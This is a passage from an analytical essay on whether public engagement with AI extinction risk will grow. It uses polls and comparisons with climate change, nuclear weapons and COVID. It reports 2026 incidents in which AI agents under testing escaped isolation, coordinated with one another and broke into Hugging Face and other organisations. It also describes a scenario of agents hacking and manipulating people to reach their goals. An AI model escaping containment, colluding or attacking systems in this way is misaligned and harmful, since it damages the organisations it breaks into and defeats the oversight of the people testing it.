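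One reader doubted the first step, because a company can quietly withdraw a language model that does a job badly. Herd replied that managers who have just replaced their staff with agents won't want to hire everyone back and admit the mistake.

The last step is more doubtful. Suppose Denise's dental practice installs an AI system to answer the phone, and it double-books the hygienist and tells a patient that the dentist has retired. Denise might wonder what it would do with more responsibility. She might also conclude that something that can't manage an appointment book is not going to take over the world. Herd expects many people to take comfort in this way, and lists as an open question why incompetence should alarm anyone. Any such alarm would be partly confused, because a superintelligent system would not fail in the ways a clumsy one does. Herd granted this too, but thought people would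 stay worried after noticing the difference, "Because they should be." This may justify their worry, but it doesn't support the prediction that they will stay worried.

Herd expected the scenario to be wrong in many ways, some of them important, and feared that the alarm might come too late to affect how companies use the first really dangerous systems.

### Agents that were too capable

The incidents that got the most attention in 2026 were break-ins by AI agents, not blunders by office assistants. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that large numbers of agents had worked together, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the break-in along with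 similar escapes by Anthropic's models. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised at least three organisations.

Nora's mother would never have worked with these agents, because the companies were still testing them. Another of Herd's readers had predicted that if the most powerful models stayed inside the companies, the public would judge AI by its clumsy products and not know what the private models could do. Herd agreed that much depended on this. The break-in gave the public an accidental look at the private models, and Herd's scenario had not relied on such an accident.

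Herd was more accurate about how agents would misbehave. In its scenario, they hack, steal and manipulate people because these would be sensible ways to reach their assigned goals if they were competent enough to get away with it. By July 2026, some real agents were competent enough.

### What people searched for and shared

Internet searches are a rough measure of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the interest didn't last. The British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches.

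Deaths linked to AI drew far more attention. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, after reports of a Belgian man's death, and in October 2024, after reports of the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. They rose most in August 2025, when news organisations reported the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" climbed noticeably above zero only then. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by the availability heuristic, our tendency to judge how common something is by how easily we can think of an example. People could now think of Raine's death, but they had no example of human extinction to think of.

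Charts like these can easily mislead. Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so it doesn't show the number of searches. If people searched for "AI suicide" 200,000 times in the busiest week and for "AI extinction" 2,000 times, the second figure would appear as 1 and be barely visible. The choice of phrase also matters, because a frightened person may type "will AI kill us" instead. And a person who looks up a news story about a death may just want to know what happened. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and don't predict whether people will stay engaged.

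They also found a smaller peak in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025, which they attribute to the reports about suicide. Their only evidence is the timing, but they date the peak to the middle of the month and the suicide stories to the end. Whatever caused that peak, one tragic story about a chatbot evidently prompted more searches about regulation than the Bletchley summit did.

#### Two resignations

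In September 2026 a warning about extinction from AI finally spread as widely as news of a tragedy. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. PBS News Hour reported the next day that the post had more than 70 million views, and by 10 September Newton put the figure at 159 million. Evan Hubinger agreed in a reply that AI could kill everyone, and that reply had another 41 million views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures include people who scrolled past and repeat views by the same person, but they are still far larger than the usual audience for AI safety.

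Hubinger had been giving similar warnings in public since at least 2022. Newton, a technology journalist, admits that Coxon's post made little impression at first because so many people had already left AI companies over safety. Another safety researcher, distressed about the pace of progress, had resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry, which caused only a minor stir.

These two resignations are close to a natural experiment, since the company and the complaint were much the same, but one happened before the attack on Hugging Face and the other after it. Newton thinks the attack is part of the reason people listened the second time, along with a general turn against AI and Anthropic's growth into a $965 billion company. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) also links the response to the attack. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally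 went mainstream*, also thinks a familiar message was met with new fear.

It is still a poor experiment, because any of several other things could have made the difference without the break-in. Coxon wrote a blunter message, and a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had published several worried blog posts that weekend, including one by its chief scientist. The heads of the leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #81* that this call increased public attention further.

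Congress may need both an incident and someone to explain why it matters before it responds much. The timing of Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some support to this. The investigation became public on 10 September, eight weeks after the news of the attack and two days after Coxon resigned.

The view counts don't measure how long the interest lasted. One discouraging sign is that when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem, the share naming technology stayed at 1 per cent in September and October.

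### Whether repeated questions moved

People can share a post without changing their opinion. To see whether these events changed anyone's mind, we need a poll question asked in the same words before and after them.

| Event | Repeated question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
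| Reports about Adam Raine, August 2025 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April 2026) |
| Reports about Adam Raine, August 2025 | YouGov: AI will affect society negatively | 47% (June 2025) | 47% (March 2026) |
| Reports about Adam Raine, August 2025 | Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Break-in of July 2026 and warnings of September | Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

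Only the Gallup figure changed by more than chance would explain, and its two surveys were a year apart, so the change is hard to attribute to one news story. Gallup also finished its 2026 interviews two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so some people were turning against AI before the incidents that supposedly alarmed them. The largest jump on any of these questions came earlier still, when the share of people expecting AI to affect society negatively rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025.

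The Quinnipiac University Poll result is the most surprising, because the balance of expected harm and good did not change over six months of break-ins, resignations and warnings. But the question was about people's day-to-day lives. Denise could become much more afraid of what OpenAI was testing without changing her opinion of the AI in her phone. The question is therefore a poor measure of whether people fear for humanity, though a good one of whether they are getting fed up with AI.

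Other questions suggest that fear did increase. YouGov's September poll found concerns rising quickly, with 53 per cent of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Liberals were much more concerned about AI ending humanity in 2026 than in 2023, though some or all of that increase may have come before Coxon's resignation. Conservatives had heard about the same incidents but were no more worried than in 2023.

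Reinterviewing the same people measures change more reliably than comparing two different samples. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned a panel of about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, within days of the first news about Hugging Face, so the panel is of limited use for measuring the effect of that news.

### Using AI

Herd's scenario also assumes that people will grow more suspicious of AI as they get to know it. But at any one time, the people who know it best are the least worried. In March 2026, 47 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI's effects on society would be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62 per cent said so, and only 4 per cent expected mostly positive effects.

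Worry may stop some people from using AI, so if users are calmer than non-users, that does not show that using AI calmed them. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of people in a British survey deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

The trend over time is a better test of whether using AI reassures people. Suppose half of a country uses AI, and 40 per cent of users and 60 per cent of non-users think it does more harm than good. If use rose to three-quarters of the country a year later, and the new users came to think like the old ones, the overall figure would drop from 50 to 45 per cent. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that in the United States, use has grown but opinions have become worse. If using AI does reassure people, something else has alarmed them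 enough to more than offset that effect.

Young adults, who grew up with AI, are the clearest case. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 now say it does more harm than good, according to Semafor. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a similar group in their five-country survey, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites. They use AI avidly and are more willing than most to let it manage their money or mentor their children, but they are also acutely worried about it, especially about their jobs. The survey shows that use and worry can go together, but not that use leads to worry, because the researchers defined the group partly by its worry.

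Familiarity can also make people negative about AI without making them afraid. In Britain, the share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) suggests that people may feel AI isn't living up to the hype, and only 35 per cent said it had profoundly changed their daily lives. People who are disappointed with AI and people who are terrified of it will both answer a general question negatively, but those who are disappointed probably think the danger is smaller than they did before. Disappointment may explain at least some of the negative shift in opinion since 2023, which would count against Herd's forecast.

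### Fearing for one's job

A growing share of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The table gives the survey figures from Pew Research Center (2026).

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Among adults under 30, fear of job losses and general concern about AI have risen together, as we would expect if the fear made people more worried about AI in general. But among people aged 50 to 64, general concern has fallen since 2023, even though they too have become slightly more likely to expect job losses. Perhaps people close to retirement expect AI to take jobs, but not their own.

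Few surveys separate those two beliefs. Nearly eight in ten Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, but people can expect that without fearing for themselves. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* comes closer to measuring personal fear. One in three British adults thought AI could put their own job at risk, including nearly half of those under 50. The share worried about employment in general had risen by 13 points in a year, to 54 per cent. But one in eight British employers had made redundancies in the past year and real wages were stagnating, so people also had reasons unrelated to AI to worry about work.

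None of this shows that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI go on to worry that it endangers humanity. Losing work to a machine might lead them there by making its abilities feel real, but it might also leave them too busy looking for another job. Americans seem able to keep their feelings about different parts of AI separate. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, they were optimistic about AI's scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

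### Whether a warning shot can teach anything

Some people who worry about AI half hope for a small disaster because they think it would make the public take the danger seriously. Others think this hope is unrealistic as well as callous.

One campaigner for a pause argues that an event works as a warning shot only on people who already know what it would mean. They need to recognise it quickly as the thing they were told to look out for, and to know what to do next. If an AI system in charge of intensive care machines decided to let several thousand patients die, the news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, and another a faulty software update. By the time an investigation found the real cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. The campaigner's own warning shot was seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, which prompted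 a change of career. But the campaigner, unlike most of ChatGPT's first users, had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could do that.

This account closely fits the long-time reader of AI safety writing who felt the danger only after the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits the wider public less well. Long before 2026, more than four in ten Americans said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, and almost everyone has heard of *The Terminator*. So even people who had never read an argument for AI danger may have had a crude way to interpret a story about rogue agents. The cause of the break-in was also much clearer than the cause in the hospital example.

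The essayist Gwern argued in 2023, after Bing Chat had been hostile to some of its users, that people have to infer whether an incident is a warning shot. When a small child says something that would be chilling from an adult, parents laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people. If many didn't, the same remark would be frightening. Similarly, whether Bing Chat's threats were funny depended on what one expected its successors to be like, and people couldn't tell that from the threats alone. On this view, educating people about AI beforehand may not be enough, because two well-informed people who already disagree about where AI is heading can watch the same incident and disagree about whether it was a warning.

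Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to draw the wrong conclusion even from a serious AI disaster. They argue that a superintelligent system that wanted to harm us would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any AI disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine that a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then say that bad people were the real danger, and that the companies must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that the AI needed to be more intelligent.

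Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their main historical example. Some biologists had warned for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 these experiments were continuing largely unhindered around the world, even though researchers couldn't rule out that the pandemic had started in a laboratory. The American government, however, seemed inclined to stop funding them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the subject may even have become harder to deal with because it is now political.

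They give one example of a shock that did lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an excuse. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who wanted one were ready.

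On this theory, unlike the campaigner's, a few prepared officials can be enough even if the public does not understand what an incident means. Research on natural disasters gives this some support. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in the 1990s that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to get American politicians working on prevention, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready with proposals. In 2026 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban superintelligence ready in early September, just as public attention soared, though it has not passed.

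In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the world had met earlier signs of danger with "a collective shrug", and that it wouldn't be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape. It was news a year later, but Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right that people misread the signs. Even after the warnings about rogue agents, more Americans told Quinnipiac they feared people using AI than said they feared autonomous agents. Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for that question with its results, though, so the incidents may have narrowed the gap.

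A reply to these arguments, circulated in August 2026, held that AI danger can get attention without a disaster first, because it differs from the hazards people usually compare it with. Politicians could wait for most disasters to happen, since their own lives weren't at stake and they could act when voters demanded it. But a single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians, so the reply argued that they should take the risk as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. It also pointed out that concern had grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and that a harmless incident or a public statement can draw attention.

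The last point is the strongest, since nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face. But the reply depends on politicians already believing the danger is real, which is what an incident was supposed to convince them of. President Trump would presumably die too if humanity ended, yet in September he blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Even a senator who believes the danger is real has less reason to act than the reply suggests. One vote in a hundred barely changes the senator's chance of being killed by AI, but the senator could easily lose the next election over it.

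## Whether engagement is only a matter of time

Herd forecasts a shift in opinion without saying when it will happen, who will shift, or how far. Without a date, someone who believes the forecast can respond to every disappointing poll by saying the shift hasn't happened yet. By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI, and voters in dozens of places had acted against data centres. One reader could conclude that the public has already engaged, and another that almost nobody has engaged with the danger Herd meant.

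A testable forecast must specify a group of people, a level of engagement and a deadline. One such forecast is that when Americans next elect a president, in November 2028, at least one in ten adults will have named AI for the past year when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. The forecast also requires supporters of each party to be at least half as likely to name AI as supporters of the other. These thresholds are arbitrary, and Gallup would have to count answers about AI separately. But Gallup's whole technology category stood at 1 per cent in October 2026, so the forecast could easily be wrong.

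### Four courses opinion could take

If lack of attention is the only obstacle, we should expect concern to spread steadily as more people hear about the danger.

Engagement might instead jump when an event makes everyone pay attention at once. In a discussion of the poll by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. Lakshya Jain compared the situation to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans in 2022.

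Concern might also rise and then fade. The economist Anthony Downs called this the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 essay about the environment. At first only experts are alarmed. Then the public discovers the problem and becomes enthusiastic about solving it. As people gradually realise what a solution would require, they lose interest, often before the problem is solved.

Finally, opinion might polarise, with political groups moving towards opposed views.

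| Course | Concern, when a pollster asks about AI | AI named without prompting as the top problem | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spread | Rises a few points a year | Rises slowly, probably later | Stays small |
| Sudden jump | Flat, then leaps within weeks | Leaps at about the same time | Small, at least at first |
| Rise and fall | Rises, then slips back | Rises, then returns to almost nothing | Stays small |
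| Polarisation | Rises in one party and stalls or falls in the other | Rises mainly in one party | Widens every year |

One good year for campaigners isn't enough to show which of these courses public opinion is taking, because any of them could start with a ten-point rise. Opinion can also follow several of them in turn.

### Climate change

Scientists have been explaining climate change to the public for almost forty years. If you look only at national totals, concern seems to have spread, though slowly and with setbacks. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 44 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about it in March 2026, up from 25 per cent in 2011. The share who expect it to threaten their own way of life has risen from 25 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent.

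The totals don't show the growing split between Democrats and Republicans. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990 the two parties worried about global warming almost equally. By 2010 they were further apart on it than on healthcare, terrorism, illegal immigration or any other national problem Gallup asked about. The table combines figures from Guber and Gallup.

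| Belief | Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1998 | 46 | 47 |
| | 2008 | 76 | 41 |
| | 2026 | 82 | 28 |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2001 | 72 | 52 |
| | 2026 | 90 | 28 |

The evidence for human-caused warming became much stronger over this period, and Republicans became less likely to believe in it.

Lack of attention can't explain this. In 1992, 22 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they didn't understand global warming at all, and by 2010 only 3 per cent said so. But the parties were further apart among people who said they understood it well, with Democrats in that group more worried than other Democrats and Republicans less worried than other Republicans. Guber concludes that as people learn about an issue, they also learn where their party stands on it. The data can't prove this, because people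 rated their own understanding, and strong partisans may just be surer of themselves. If Guber is right, learning about global warming made Republicans less worried, which counts against the idea that engagement will persuade people.

Meyer (2018) offers better evidence that politicians cause some of the split. States that elect Republican governors differ from other states in many ways, so Meyer focused on close elections. States that narrowly elected a Republican should be much like states that narrowly rejected one, apart from who governs them. A Republican victory made Republican residents 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming, and had no such effect on Democrats.

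Herd warned of this danger in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, using Guber's study to argue that AI could go the same way. He attributed the split to motivated reasoning and the social rewards for agreeing with one's friends. Herd thought there was still time to avoid it, because people's beliefs about AI were not yet strong and did not follow tribal lines. Herd advised being humble, and especially not overstating one's certainty, because a busy listener told that doom is 99 per cent likely will assume the speaker is crazy. That may help in conversation, but it can't stop a president or a governor from taking a side.

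AI might not divide the public by party as climate change did. Republicans had long objected to taxes and regulation, the obvious remedies for climate change, and many lived in states that produced oil or coal. The AI industry has supporters and opponents in both parties, and conservative farmers have joined environmentalists in opposing data centres. AI also changes so fast that people may notice it before they hear what their party thinks of it. However, the public split over climate change even though climate scientists largely agreed. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so a politician who wants to dismiss the danger can easily find an expert to quote.

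A partisan split doesn't stop policy altogether. Democrats passed large climate programmes when they held power, and President Trump then set about reversing them. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) finds that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans think the federal government does too little. More hopefully, 54 per cent of Republicans support taking part in international efforts on climate change, and Republicans under 30 are more than twice as likely as those over 50 to want the government to do more. A country can withstand a few wasted years on a problem that builds up over a century, though they do harm. It may not withstand them with AI, if a company could build an uncontrollable system while the rules were suspended.

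### Nuclear weapons

A few physicists with an abstract argument were enough to make governments take nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had built one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a new kind of extremely powerful bomb might be possible. By 1942 the United States had a huge secret programme to build it, and the first test took place in July 1945. The public had no part in this, because almost nobody outside the programme knew about it.

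But the argument persuaded Roosevelt to build the bomb. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed getting rid of nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on whether inspections or disarmament should come first, and both went on to build thousands. A government that suddenly believes in superintelligence might also decide to build it before its rivals do. It might be restrained by the fact that a misaligned system, unlike a bomb, would not do what its owner wants and would threaten its owner as well. But an official who accepts that AI is powerful and not that it is hard to control has good reason to hurry.

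Once the public knew about the bomb, its opinions barely moved for forty years. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. In one survey, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, and 77 per cent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if both sides joined in. Yet most Americans rarely worried about nuclear war and took no action, such as writing letters, signing petitions or joining organisations.

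None of the four courses describes how the public responded to nuclear war. Americans largely agreed about the danger, across age, income and political ideology, but most never became engaged. A prediction in 1946 that they eventually would had still not come true by 1986. Some people did become active, and hundreds of thousands marched in New York in June 1982, but Fiske found that activists' opinions were only a little stronger than everyone else's. Activists stood out because they thought about nuclear war every day and believed that ordinary citizens could help prevent it. If AI is similar, feeling powerless, as Ron Theusch did, may hold people back more than a lack of worry does.

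#### *The Day After*

About 100 million people watched the nuclear war film *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the nuclear freeze debate expected it to change minds. Supporters of a freeze organised viewing parties, conservatives feared public hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules for distraught patients, most of whom never came.

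More than a dozen studies of *The Day After* found no change in what people wanted the government to do. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. The film did not change people's views on weapons or start a new movement, and the one surprise was that it helped President Reagan. People did imagine nuclear war more bleakly and think about it more, but by Fiske's account this faded after several weeks. People who hadn't watched the film were affected too, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself.

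Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, objected that polls about government policy had missed much of the film's effect. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. More of them now intended to do something about nuclear war, but they also felt less able to make a difference. The second change works against the first, and people often don't act on their intentions. The lack of any effect on policy views is also less surprising than it sounds, because as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze by 1982, and a film can't convert people who already agree with it. Concern about AI was already widespread by autumn 2026, so a film about it might have the same problem.

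Reagan watched the film and wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed". He still deployed new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to scrap a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union had a new leader by then, so the film may have contributed little or nothing to the treaty.

Nobody needed persuading that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous, but the danger stayed much the same from year to year, which made it easy to get used to. AI gives people more to notice, though its danger is easier to doubt.

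#### What remains when attention fades

A brief burst of attention can still be useful if governments act during it. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. By the end of that year, the United States had a new Environmental Protection Agency and a much stronger Clean Air Act, and both remained in place after public enthusiasm faded.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested whether this is typical. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had one decade when activity peaked. In areas such as defence, welfare and transport, which peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. So attention to a problem seems to have a lasting effect on government activity.

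The figure is rough. For areas that peaked in the 1940s, "before" means only the years from 1933 to 1939, and the Cold War kept government active on defence afterwards. A government can also rename an agency without doing anything new. But the result does suggest that campaigners don't need the public to stay engaged for ever, as long as they have a law ready to pass while people are paying attention and officials who will enforce it afterwards.

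### COVID in February and March 2020

COVID, which Herd chose as a comparison, is the clearest example of a sudden jump. In the first half of February 2020, 36 per cent of Americans told Gallup they were worried that they or a family member would be exposed to the virus. A month later, 60 per cent were. The share who named the virus as the country's most important problem rose from 13 per cent in March to 45 per cent in April. People also changed how they lived, and by early April state or local governments had told most Americans to stay at home, an order that would have seemed absurd at the start of February.

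So opinion can move very fast, and people will accept large sacrifices when it does. But the jump did not last. By June about 20 per cent named the virus as the most important problem, less than half the April figure. Both parties became more alarmed between March and July, but the gap between them grew from 26 points to 39. In the middle of March, the Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the population. In July the figures were 85 and 46 per cent.

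COVID had several features that the danger of misaligned AI lacks. News organisations published daily counts of cases and deaths, which doubled every few days. People knew the virus could reach their own street, and they could protect themselves by staying at home. Nobody can publish a daily count of how close AI is to escaping human control. Job losses from AI might be the closest equivalent, since people could watch them mount up and know some of those affected.

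The jump also came late, when the virus was already spreading through American cities. Staying at home still saved many lives, because people can slow an epidemic after it has started. But by definition, they can't regain control of an AI system that has permanently escaped it, so a public that reacts to AI as quickly as it did to COVID might still react too late.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

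YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is the best available test of which course Americans are following. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, a change far too large to be chance. Among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent, which is too small a change to mean anything.

Liberal concern rose by 19 points in about three years, or roughly six points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 per cent in another three years, in autumn 2029. Suppose conservative concern stayed at 43 per cent, moderates were halfway between, and the three groups were equal in size. About 62 per cent of the country would then be concerned. A newspaper could accurately report that the public had become concerned, even though conservative concern had not changed since 2023.

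Two polls are a weak basis for a projection because they don't show what happened between them. National concern on this question was ten points lower in December 2024 than in April 2023. If concern among liberals had also dropped, to 36 per cent, it would then have risen 25 points in 21 months, or about 14 points a year. At that rate it could reach 80 per cent around the beginning of 2028. But a faster rise among liberals would not raise concern among conservatives, and it would be more likely to fade if the news of summer 2026 caused it.

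#### Why the groups parted

Cues from political leaders could explain why liberals' views on AI have shifted while conservatives' have not. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, while Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But the signals from Republicans were mixed, since Josh Hawley was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The pattern also differs from the one Meyer found for climate change, where having a Republican in office made Republicans less concerned and did not affect Democrats.

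More recent climate polls look more like the polls on AI. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49 per cent of Democrats told Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change, and since 2017 the average has been 69 per cent. Among Republicans, it fell from 15 per cent to 11. So the gap between the parties also widened mostly because Democrats became more worried, starting when Trump first took office. Gallup suggests that his reversal of climate policy may explain why concern is near its record in 2026. Liberals may likewise fear AI more when a president they distrust is in charge of regulating it. If so, some of their concern would disappear under a Democratic president, even if AI were just as dangerous.

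Nobody seems to have tested these explanations on AI. A pollster could do so cheaply by randomly dividing conservatives into three groups. One would be told about Trump's remark, another about Hawley's investigation and the third about neither, and then all three would be asked YouGov's question. If the answers hardly differed between the groups, party cues would be a poor explanation for the split.

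#### Polls with little or no split

Other surveys make the split look smaller. Clearer Thinking, which makes online reasoning tools, studied 16 worries about AI. Travis M.'s technical report dates the data to October 2025. People's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Age, sex, politics and the other characteristics the researchers examined explained only 8 per cent of the differences in concern between people. In spring 2026, YouGov reported that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

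The surveys found no gap in October 2025, a nine-point gap in spring 2026 and a 17-point gap that September, which suggests that the gap opened during 2026. This trend could be misleading, because the three surveys asked about different things. The first combined many worries, some of which may be more common among conservatives, and the second didn't name AI. The second also compared parties, while the third compared liberals with conservatives, who tend to be further apart because both parties contain moderates.

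The split on extinction may also matter less if people agree on what to do. Eighty-six per cent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they supported independent safety standards. Even if the other 14 per cent were all Republicans, a substantial share of Republicans must have been in favour. Similarly, many Republicans who see little harm from climate change support international efforts to address it. But leaders can safely reject a popular policy if few of their voters rank the issue highly.

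### How much time there is

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Its authors all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

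On those dates, AI could overtake the best human researchers before the next US presidential election, and about two years before liberals reach 80 per cent at their average pace. Only two of the courses would be fast enough. A sudden jump could take weeks, and a rise and fall could be enough if legislators passed something at the peak. But if a law takes a year to write, pass and bring into force, the jump has to come by the end of 2026 for the law to apply throughout 2028.

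The forecasts may be wrong. The same group expected a later date only months before, and it says a deliberate slowdown would change the timeline. If the most dangerous systems are still ten years away, six points a year is quite fast, and even the conservatives have time to change their minds. Whether "only a matter of time" is reassuring therefore depends on a technical forecast that most of the public has never considered. People who expect powerful AI soon have the least reason to be reassured, yet many of them, including Herd, say that engagement is only a matter of time.

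Timing matters because some choices about AI may be hard to undo. Companies will decide whether to let AI systems design their successors with little human supervision, and governments will decide whether to negotiate limits with one another before a rival is far ahead. Once thousands of businesses, hospitals and armies depend on a system, switching it off will be expensive even if it doesn't resist.

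Suppose these choices are made in 2027 and 2028, while Denise is still worrying about grocery prices. In 2029 the dental practice replaces her with an AI system. She starts reading about AI, joins a campaign and, like a third of the people she knows, names AI as the country's most important problem. Herd's forecast would have come true for her. If the systems were safe, she would have a good case for compensation and new rules. But if they were misaligned and already beyond anyone's control, her vote could no longer do what Herd hoped public opinion would do.

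Choices about how AI is built could go differently without everyone engaging. Physicists in 1939 had to convince only one president, and perhaps a few thousand people will make those choices in 2027. Public concern can still affect them, because a legislator who expects voters to care about AI by the next election may act before they start to care. In spring 2026, though, hardly any senior congressional staff expected AI to matter much to voters.
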